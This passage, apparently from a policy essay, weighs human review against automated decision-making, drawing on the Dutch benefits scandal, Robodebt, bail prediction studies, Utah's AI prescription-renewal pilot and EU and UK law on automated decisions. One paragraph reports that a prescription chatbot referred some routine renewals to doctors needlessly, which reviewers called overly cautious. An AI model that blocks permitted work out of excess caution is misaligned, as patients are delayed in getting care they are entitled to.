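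When the model selected a new application, the benefits office held back payment until a caseworker had reviewed it, but the model did not decide who was entitled to a benefit. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the office's later review of its staff's decisions, reports that staff decided nearly 93,000 selected applications for childcare and rent benefits by hand and reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. That rate could reflect an accurate model or heavy over-reliance, but it cannot establish either, because the office applied the law very strictly until the end of 2019. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the office to reclaim everything a family had received.

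To find out whether the model made matters worse, the office compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 selected in other ways. It found no sign that staff had handled the model's cases more harshly. For example, the law required staff to send a reminder letter before stopping a benefit for missing information. Most childcare applicants in both groups who had not fully answered the first request got no reminder, but staff sent one in 71 of 221 of the model's cases and only 14 of 197 in the comparison group.

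The comparison could not show over-reliance, that is, whether a high score had made staff more likely to cut a benefit. This is because the office deliberately sampled equal numbers of files with each outcome, such as benefits stopped, reduced or left unchanged. It could still compare how staff had treated people. The comparison group for rent benefit also turned out to be unsuitable.

The affair is therefore stronger evidence that human review failed to protect people than that reviewers deferred to a machine. Amnesty International describes other pressures on staff, including a requirement that fraud detection recover enough money to cover its own costs. Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Telling caseworkers the reasons for each score might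 have revealed the nationality indicator, but it would not have made the rules they applied less harsh.

Even a perfect caseworker, seeing one file at a time, could have judged whether that family qualified but not whether the model was sending too many foreign families for review. Checking that requires figures for the whole population, and this need is the strongest argument for Green's approach in this case. Under his rules, the office would have had to defend the indicator in public before using it.

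Families suffered debts of tens of thousands of euros, evictions and divorces. Tens of thousands of parents came forward as victims, and the Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. Political blame therefore reached the cabinet instead of falling mainly on caseworkers, but only after the authorities had treated parents as fraudsters for years.

### Robodebt

The Australian government removed most of the human checking from its process for claiming welfare debts. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, had long compared the income that benefit recipients reported with their tax records. When the two did not match, staff usually investigated before claiming a debt, for example by getting payslips from an employer. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, an automated system asked recipients to explain the mismatch themselves. If they did not reply or could not find the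 records, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

Averaging annual income over 26 fortnights went wrong for anyone whose income varied, because benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The student's annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appeared to have hidden earnings during the 13 fortnights without work.

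The legal fault was that an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not establish a debt from an average. In practice, it had also left recipients to disprove debts it had not established. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

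Before Robodebt, the search for evidence protected people, not the mere presence of a reviewer. An employee who obtained the student's payslips would have seen that there was no debt, but one instructed to average the income would have made the same mistake as the computer. The government removed the search along with the staff, which left recipients to deal with the system's errors by finding payslips that were sometimes years old.

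The case also shows that an institution can review its own plans, find a fatal flaw and carry on, which is a risk for Green's approach. The royal commission found that government lawyers had advised, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful, but that the proposal put to Cabinet left this out. Publication would have made the advice harder to ignore, so Green's last step matters as much as the written justification.

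### When neither check is enough

Institutional review is slow, and algorithms can change quickly. The Dutch office retrained its model regularly, adding and removing indicators, so an approval given in spring might not have applied to the model in use by autumn. Requiring new approval for every change would delay corrections, but waiving it could allow another nationality indicator.

A council can examine a benefits model's overall error rates without learning about a parent whose form lacks a signature because the other parent is in hospital. Green proposes keeping people in charge of decisions that need discretion and continuing to monitor them. Protecting that parent would still depend on a caseworker with the time and authority to listen.

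If reviewers cannot catch a system's errors and the institution would discover them only after serious harm, the remaining option is not to use the system. This argument for prohibition depends on the evidence, so it might no longer hold if oversight improved or the system became more accurate.

Green's red lines rest on a different argument. He would ban police use of facial recognition, and he cites critics who think predictive policing violates basic rights however well it works. In such cases, effective reviewers would make matters worse by making an unjust system harder to oppose. People who do not share that moral judgement have no reason to accept the ban, and they could not settle the disagreement with accuracy figures.

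Amnesty International wants the Dutch government to ban self-learning algorithms in public decisions that affect people's rights, and to stop using systems whose workings are hidden in areas such as benefit fraud. The benefits office replies, in effect, that it cannot check every application by hand and needs some way to choose which ones to check. Random checks would avoid profiling but would probably find fewer errors. Letting officials choose would not guarantee fairness either, as the Ghanaian investigation showed.

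Amnesty International also calls for a narrower ban, which is easier to defend, on using nationality, ethnicity or close substitutes for them to score people for possible fraud. This ban would be hardest to apply to the substitutes. A 2022 analysis, summarised in the benefits office's study, found that another of the model's indicators, linked to citizen service numbers, also had a discriminatory effect. Deleting the nationality field would not have removed that effect, and a caseworker looking at a single file could not have found it.

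## The case for letting accurate systems decide alone

Green would let a well-tested algorithm make routine decisions that need little discretion. A more radical position is that a system should also make high-stakes decisions alone wherever it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In the mammogram example, the system alone got three more scans right out of 100 than the doctor who could overrule it. At that rate, letting doctors overrule the system in a programme that reads a million scans would lead to 30,000 more wrong decisions, some of them missed cancers. In a bail court, the equivalent mistakes would keep people in jail who would have returned for trial. On this view, anyone who insists on a human step has to show that it does more good than harm.

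### People against formulas

The argument goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of combining the same information about a person. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the information and makes a judgement, while in the statistical or mechanical method, a fixed rule such as an equation produces the answer. Meehl reviewed 20 studies of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas generally did at least as well as the experts.

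*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a typical comparison between human judges and a statistical rule. Twenty-nine judges used scores from a personality questionnaire to decide whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them was right 67% of the time. A rule that added three of the scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time.

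*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Predictions made by formula were about 10% more accurate on average than those made by experts. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in only 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties. A tie favours the formula if it is cheaper, but it is not a reason to remove a person who does something useful besides predicting.

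These studies compare ways of combining information, but somebody still has to gather it. In the Robodebt scheme, for example, a better equation could not have made up for the missing payslips.

### Why inconsistency costs accuracy

Dawes and colleagues thought formulas won partly because they give the same answer to the same facts, whereas tiredness or a recent case can sway an expert. Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court, and the court's policy is to jail only people whose risk is above 35%:

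| | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 10% | Release |
| Judge B | 20% | Release |
| Judge C | 40% | Jail |
| Judge D | 50% | Jail |
| Formula | 33% | Release |

Judges' estimates can be exactly right on average but vary so much that a defendant's liberty depends on who is sitting that day, while a formula that is slightly wrong every time can still always reach the right decision. The economist Mullainathan describes this problem in American criminal justice, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and one judge's decisions vary from day to day. Behavioural scientists call this variation noise.

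### The bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which Mullainathan co-wrote, is the best-known attempt to measure the harm such errors cause. The researchers used records of 758,027 defendants who faced a bail decision in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court.

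The researchers then simulated decisions based on the algorithm's ranking. With the same number of people in jail, missed appearances fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the courts could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed appearances.

Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. If judges jailed people for good reasons that the records do not show, such as threatening behaviour in the courtroom, those people would be riskier than released defendants with similar records, and the algorithm would look better than it was.

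Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones, since the courts assigned cases more or less at random. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 15 miss court, and the stricter judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court. The algorithm then picks 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because all 90 were released, we know which of them missed court. If six of the 10 did, only nine of the remaining 80 did, so the algorithm jails as many people as the stricter judge but has three fewer missed court dates.

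The method can test only the effect of jailing more people than the most lenient judges do. The estimate of 41.9% fewer people in jail therefore still depends on assumptions about how people whom every judge would have jailed would behave if released. The estimate also comes from a simulation, so it shows what the algorithm might achieve if courts always followed it.

### People abandon algorithms that make mistakes

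Supporters of automation doubt that courts would always follow an automated system's advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people predicted from application forms how well real business students had done. Some watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. Each then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

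The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five studies. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error in the student task, and 90% to 97% more in a task about airline passengers. But people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. In total, 741 participants saw both the model and a person make forecasts. Although 83% of them saw the model do better, the group was still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a person make larger mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

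In the first study, the model missed a student's true percentile by about 23 points on average, compared with 27 for the participants. An error that large was a fair reason to doubt the model, but not to prefer the participants' less accurate estimates.

Other experiments found the opposite. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report six experiments in which laypeople followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two results could both be true if people trust algorithms at first and lose that trust when they see errors. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had no experience with the model's forecasts or their own were more confident in the model's.

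Over-reliance and algorithm aversion may therefore affect the same workplace. Removing the reviewer eliminates both, but it also eliminates the good overrides. A less drastic remedy is for the employer to allow small adjustments, which could keep most of the algorithm's accuracy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

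### Scans and prescriptions

Most of this evidence predates current AI, and the formulas in it usually gave advice or were tested in experiments. IDx-DR, an early medical system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, went further. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of those without it. Patients with a positive result are referred to an eye specialist, so the system decides who needs to see one but does not choose the treatment.

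Utah is testing a system that would make a treatment decision. In January 2026 the state waived its rules so that the company Doctronic could use an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions, which the law reserves for licensed professionals. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either renews it or transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

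Doctronic argues that delays in renewing prescriptions cause deaths. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that 125,000 Americans die preventable deaths each year because patients do not take their medication as prescribed, and he attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles to getting prescriptions. Those obstacles include cost as well as missing refills, so the figures do not show how many deaths faster renewals would prevent.

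Doctronic's doctors reviewed the chatbot's decisions during the first five months. For every 100 requests, the results work out roughly as follows:

- The chatbot recommended renewal in 72. The first doctor agreed in about 66 of these, and in all but two at least one of two doctors thought renewal appropriate.
- It referred the other 28 to a doctor. Reviewers thought 19 of these referrals were right and nine were overly cautious.

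These figures measure agreement with the chatbot, and that agreement can reflect over-reliance. The reviewers worked for the company and judged each case on the information the chatbot had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about. The second doctor looked only at cases where the first had not approved the renewal, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The state has begun an independent review.

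Seven months into the pilot, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so Utah had not yet tested the system deciding alone. The company plans to check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefit either. Even so, the experiment has grown, and in October 2026 *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

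*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists a doctor's review of the first 250 patients among the pilot's safeguards. That is a small number for detecting rare harm. Even if there were no serious errors among those patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. Statisticians get this limit by dividing three by the number of cases.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot to be suspended. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that some expert critics, including Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, do not oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

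### Whether a given system is accurate enough

Formulas have a long record of beating experts, but that doesn't show that any particular product will. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, the risk tool in the Loomis case, predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Judges might do even worse, but a court should check whether they do before letting the tool decide.

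Some outcomes are hard for any system to predict. Scimex's *AI tools fall short in predicting suicide, study finds* (2025) reports that an analysis of 53 studies found machine learning too inaccurate to screen people for suicide risk or decide who should get help first. A system can also do well on the data used to build it and fail elsewhere. 2 Minute Medicine describes work by Chekroud and colleagues in which models for predicting patients' response to treatment did no better than chance outside their original data. Supporters of automation can accept these findings because they argue only for systems that have outperformed human decision-makers on new cases in the place where they will be used.

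### What the prediction leaves out

A system can accurately predict something that is the wrong basis for the decision. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that selected patients for extra care. The software scored patients by their predicted medical costs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Mullainathan co-wrote this study too, so the objection comes partly from people who see great promise in algorithms.

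In the bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether reducing missed appearances would worsen other outcomes. In their simulations, the algorithm could also reduce every category of crime they measured, including violent crime, and reduce racial disparities in jailing. But they had to measure crime by arrests, which partly reflect where police choose to look. They also could not quantify some things a judge might care about, such as a defendant's children.

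Defenders of formulas usually reply that a formula's goal is at least explicit, so the public can dispute it, while a judge's priorities may remain hidden. But the public can dispute the goal only if the authorities publish it, and even then some people will object on grounds of dignity to a machine deciding their case at all.

### The same mistake everywhere

A consistent system is dangerous when it is wrong because it repeats the same error in every similar case. Suppose the formula in the bail example had put the defendant's risk at 40% instead of 33%. Its error would be 10 percentage points, still smaller than the four judges' average error of 15. Yet following the formula would mean jailing all 1,000 defendants of this type, while the judges would jail about 500. Robodebt similarly applied one bad assumption across many cases.

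Supporters answer that a repeated error is easier to find and one software update can correct it, whereas a thousand inconsistent judges would need correcting individually. That is true if someone checks the system's decisions. Suppose 10 of 10,000 automatic renewals share a dangerous fault, and doctors check a random 10%. The chance that they miss all 10 is about 35% (0.9^10). Even when they find the fault, they usually find it too late for most of the patients affected. An institution must then act on what it finds, which the Australian government failed to do with Robodebt.

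### Cases outside the data

Meehl himself raised the problem of rare events. A formula might correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Toma and Yusupov (2026) give a medical example in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Children's wrists contain growth plates that adults' lack, and software trained on patients of mixed ages can wrongly report disease in healthy children.

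Meehl's followers reply that experts too often think they have found a "broken leg", a rare fact that justifies overriding the formula. If most overrides make decisions worse, an organisation should allow them only for a short list of clear exceptions. It can also have the system refer unusual cases to a person, as Doctronic's chatbot does. Toma and Yusupov support software that flags patients unlike those in the training data, but they warn that automating routine work leaves doctors with only the hardest diagnoses.

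Referral also requires the system to detect that a case is unusual, which is difficult when the important fact is missing from its data. A chatbot that never asks about a new symptom cannot refer the patient because of it. Making the system more cautious would catch some of these cases but send more routine ones to doctors. Doctronic is considering the opposite change. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, says the company can tune the system to approve more renewals because reviewers found some referrals overly cautious. Researchers have studied the separate question of whether doctors improve on the system when they do see a case, in meta-analyses of human–AI combinations and a trial of physicians using the language model GPT-4.

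## The case for a right to a human decision, and what the law grants

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan. A credit agency's software scores her at 61 out of 100, and the bank refuses nearly everyone who scores below 65. A bank employee sees the score and a recommendation to refuse, and confirms the refusal after 20 seconds. The score is low partly because the agency has recorded against her an unpaid €400 debt that belongs to someone else with the same name.

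People who want accurate systems to decide alone would correct the agency's data and probably remove the employee from the decision. Supporters of a right to a human decision think the bank owes the woman more than an accurate decision, even if its software predicts repayment better than its staff do.

### What people are owed besides accuracy

Treating people as individuals means judging them on their own conduct and circumstances, but the agency predicts the woman's behaviour from that of people with similar records. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and leave out qualitative facts, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, the woman might have missed payments during an illness from which she has recovered.

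The American law professor Aziz Huq rejects this as a general argument for human decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that human judgement also depends on generalisations, and that designers can give a machine detailed information about a person. He sees no obvious objection to using population statistics for predictions, since governments already use them to justify seat-belt laws.

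He takes the objection more seriously when the state has to establish a past fact. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue would have noticed if the screen had been another colour, but someone relying on the 90% figure would have guessed "blue" either way. Punishing people on this kind of statistical evidence does little to deter wrongdoing, because innocent people would get the same punishment. Robodebt's income averaging made a similar mistake. The demand for individual evidence is therefore stronger in a fraud case than in a loan application, which depends on a prediction.

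People also want reasons and a chance to contest the decision. Reasons would help the woman discover the false debt, and a hearing would let her prove that it isn't hers. Some legal theorists think a hearing matters even when it cannot change the result, because it shows respect. Huq doubts that human decisions are always more respectful. An official may rush the case or dislike the applicant, and some people may prefer an impersonal machine to having a powerful stranger examine their failings. He adds that courts and police often act without giving reasons, and that software can help explain other software.

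Another reason is that someone should be answerable for the decision. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) note in *Better together* that an AI system has no legal personality, so the law has to hold people or organisations liable for its mistakes. But a bank can be liable even if no employee approves each refusal. An employee who had 20 seconds to decide and no access to the agency's records would be easy to blame, an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

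### Judges who could stand in the defendant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a reason to keep human decision-makers that would still hold if machines became much better. They expect the argument that people catch machines' errors to "wear thin" as technology improves. In a democracy, they argue, people who make decisions about others should be open to the same kind of decision themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour could one day be the defendant, which makes the verdict a form of self-rule among equals. A machine cannot go to prison, so on their account its verdicts would not be self-rule, however accurate they were.

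In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that this possibility of trading places encourages mercy, which they consider essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate. Huq thinks mercy is a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role-reversibility is valuable because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. The disagreement depends on whether role-reversibility matters in itself. Strict limits on a machine's sentences might be enough if its purpose is to restrain harsh judges, but no limit would be enough if a verdict is legitimate only when equal citizens judge one another.

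The argument applies better to a jury than to a bank, because a jury exercises public power over a fellow citizen, while a bank deciding on a loan is making a commercial choice. Even in court, the equality is partly formal, since a wealthy judge is unlikely ever to be accused of benefit fraud.

### A right to a better machine instead

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a score is calibrated if predicted risks match what happens. If software predicts a 20% risk of default for each of 1,000 borrowers, about 200 should default. If only 100 do, the software overstates the risk and the bank is turning away good customers. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality.

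Huq prefers this right partly because human review can add mistakes. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple formula, were no longer binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers' overrides made risk predictions less accurate.

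Letting only disappointed applicants appeal might seem safer, but people with weak cases can appeal too. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines wealthy parents persuading officials to raise grades that a system had correctly set low. The effect depends on who appeals and how well the reviewers tell the cases apart. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and 300 people appeal:

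| | Appeals | Reversed by lenient reviewers | Reversed by reviewers who require proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 60 | 42 | 42 |
| Rightly refused | 240 | 60 | 12 |
| **Mistakes after appeals, out of 1,000** | | **118** | **70** |

The lenient reviewers correct 42 mistakes but make 60 new ones. The stricter reviewers cut the total from 100 to 70.

Most of Huq's evidence concerns officials who replaced a prediction with their own judgement. Checking whether a debt belongs to the right person is a different task, and a reviewer with documents can often do it reliably. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One employee investigated and found the mistake. Huq would rather improve the data for everyone than rely on such corrections, but cases like Taylor's show why people need a way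 to report errors in the meantime.

Calibration is also a property of a whole system. The agency's scores could be well calibrated across a million borrowers even if one woman's file listed a debt she did not owe. To test the calibration herself, she would need to know how thousands of other loans turned out, so she would depend on a regulator or court to do it. A right to have the facts in her file checked would complement Huq's right.

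Huq would not let machines make decisions that require moral judgement, or those that lack a good measure for a machine to predict, as may be true of some employees' job performance. But he warns that a general preference for people has drawbacks. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using an effective system for locating defective water pipes. The people who took over found them far less often.

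### What a reviewer who merely approves can offer

Of the reasons for a right to a human decision, a reviewer who confirms whatever the software recommends satisfies almost none:

| What the person is owed | What approval alone provides | What the reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Individual treatment | Nothing beyond the score | Facts that the software lacks |
| Reasons | At most, a repetition of the score | Knowledge of what produced it |
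| A chance to contest | Nothing | Time to examine new evidence and power to change the result |
| Someone answerable | A name to blame | Real control over the decision |
| A judge who could trade places | Someone who could, but has not judged | Their own judgement of the case |

Meeting all these needs takes a lot of time. The bank can approve 1,000 refusals in under six hours if it spends 20 seconds on each, but proper reviews of 20 minutes each would take 333 hours. Reviewing only the 300 refusals that people appealed would take 100 hours. This is a practical argument for guaranteeing review on request, as long as people know about the decision and understand it well enough to challenge it.

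### Article 22 of the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, comes closest to creating a right to a human decision. Its Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal effect or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, work performance or finances.

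An organisation can still automate a significant decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In these cases, Article 22 guarantees human review after a machine has decided, which is weaker than a right to have a person decide in the first place.

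The word "solely" creates the token-reviewer loophole that Green criticises. European data protection authorities have tried to close it with guidance that requires meaningful involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the exact requirements are still unclear and that an outsider can rarely prove whether a person really decided.

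#### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that lenders made the decisions and that it only gave them information.

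The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the woman's legal protection, since the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could deny having made a decision. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it protects people even if they do not invoke it.

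This makes over-reliance legally important. A lender that nearly always follows a score cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal. But the Court did not say what percentage of decisions must follow the score to count as "strongly". If a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 people with low scores, the scores may have decided those cases, or employees may have reached the same answers from other evidence. A court would need to know what the employees looked at and whether they would have decided differently without the score.

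#### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025 the Court considered how much a person can learn about an automated decision (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her personal data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be. For the woman seeking a loan, the agency could say that her score would have been 68 without the €400 debt. She would then know what to dispute, and that winning would put her above the bank's threshold.

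A company that claims some of the information is a trade secret must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law cannot set a rule that always favours the company.

### How the AI Act divides responsibility

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on the companies that develop AI systems, which it calls providers, and on the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. In the loan example, a company that supplied the scoring system would be its provider and the bank a deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

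Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that the provider must help them stay alert to "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which it calls automation bias. Article 14 also sets a two-person rule for certain biometric identification systems.

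Article 26 covers the deployer, in this case the bank. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system works. If it uses a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about someone, it must also tell that person.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a human played a real part in making the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

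#### Why awareness is not enough

Knowing about automation bias does not remove it, and a warning did not protect the students in Skitka's flying experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the awareness duty as a requirement to put a warning in the manual. They argue that because Article 14 demands *effective* oversight, providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely.

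The duty also falls on the provider, which has less control than the bank over many of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the bank sets the workload. Article 26, which sets out the bank's duties, never mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could reasonably read it together with Article 14, so that the bank's duty to train and support overseers would include making them aware of the bias. Corrêa and colleagues also find that the Act lacks rules on the organisation and duration of oversight.

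Enforcement is difficult too. One refusal rarely proves automation bias, because an unbiased employee could have reached the same result. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert evidence about working conditions is the most practical proof, and timestamps showing hundreds of 20-second approvals could help. Someone also has to establish what the right decision would have been. In their hiring example, a provider counts a selection as fair if each minority group's success rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Inviting three of ten women and four of ten men fails this test, because the women's rate is 75% of the men's. But an overseer is not bound by the provider's test and has to consider EU discrimination law, which relies more on context.

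A provider worried about automation bias might overcorrect, displaying so many doubts about the system's recommendations that employees reject good ones, including recommendations to lend. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on all the relevant biases, including people's tendency to distrust algorithms.

#### When the high-risk duties apply

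The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses such as credit, employment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by EU product safety laws, such as those for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
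| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after that date |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The exemption for older systems is broad. If a provider sells one copy of a scoring system before December 2027, it can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change. A private bank could therefore use an old system for years without the protections in Articles 14 and 26.

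The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is not in the postponed part of the Act, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The exemption for older systems also applies to the whole Act except its prohibitions. A person who asks for an explanation under Article 86 today may well be told that the right does not yet cover any system.

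The same amendment weakened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Article 26's training duty for overseers is still due to apply with the other high-risk rules.

The GDPR may also change. In July 2026, Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reported that a separate law amending the GDPR was awaiting final approval.

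### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

This makes token review a legal question, but Parliament did not specify how long a reviewer must spend, what they must know or how often they should disagree. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

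UK law also generally lets organisations automate significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The law sets a better test for the reviewer than the text of Article 22 does, but it allows more decisions to be made without a reviewer.

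### The refused loan under these rules

A refused loan counts as a significant decision under the GDPR, so the woman first has to show that the refusal was solely automated. She can argue that the 20-second approval was a token gesture. She can also argue, citing the *SCHUFA* ruling, that the agency itself made the decision, because the bank drew strongly on its score. The bank's records would help her, particularly if they showed that employees almost never lent to anyone with a score below 65.

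The agency would then need a legal basis for its automated decision. It has no loan contract with her, so it would probably need her explicit consent or a law that authorises credit scoring. The bank might argue that automation was necessary for the contract, but a court could ask why a person could not have decided. Even if the bank won that argument, it would have to offer her human review.

Her most useful step is to ask the agency for an explanation. Once she learns that the false debt lowered her score by seven points, she can use her separate GDPR right to have inaccurate data corrected, then apply again with a score of 68. If the bank reviews the old refusal instead, the reviewer needs to see more than the original score and have the authority to accept her proof and change the result.

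Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not help her in December 2026. If the bank refused her in 2028 using a new high-risk system, it would have to give its overseer proper training and authority, tell her that it was using the system, and explain the system's role. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the refusal could still be an automated decision under the GDPR even if the bank complied with the AI Act. An alert, well-trained employee can still work in a process where the score settles almost every case. Laux and Ruschemeier also think SCHUFA's scoring system probably falls outside the AI Act because it does not meet the Act's definition of AI. A credit agency can therefore be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR without having duties under Article 14 of the AI Act.

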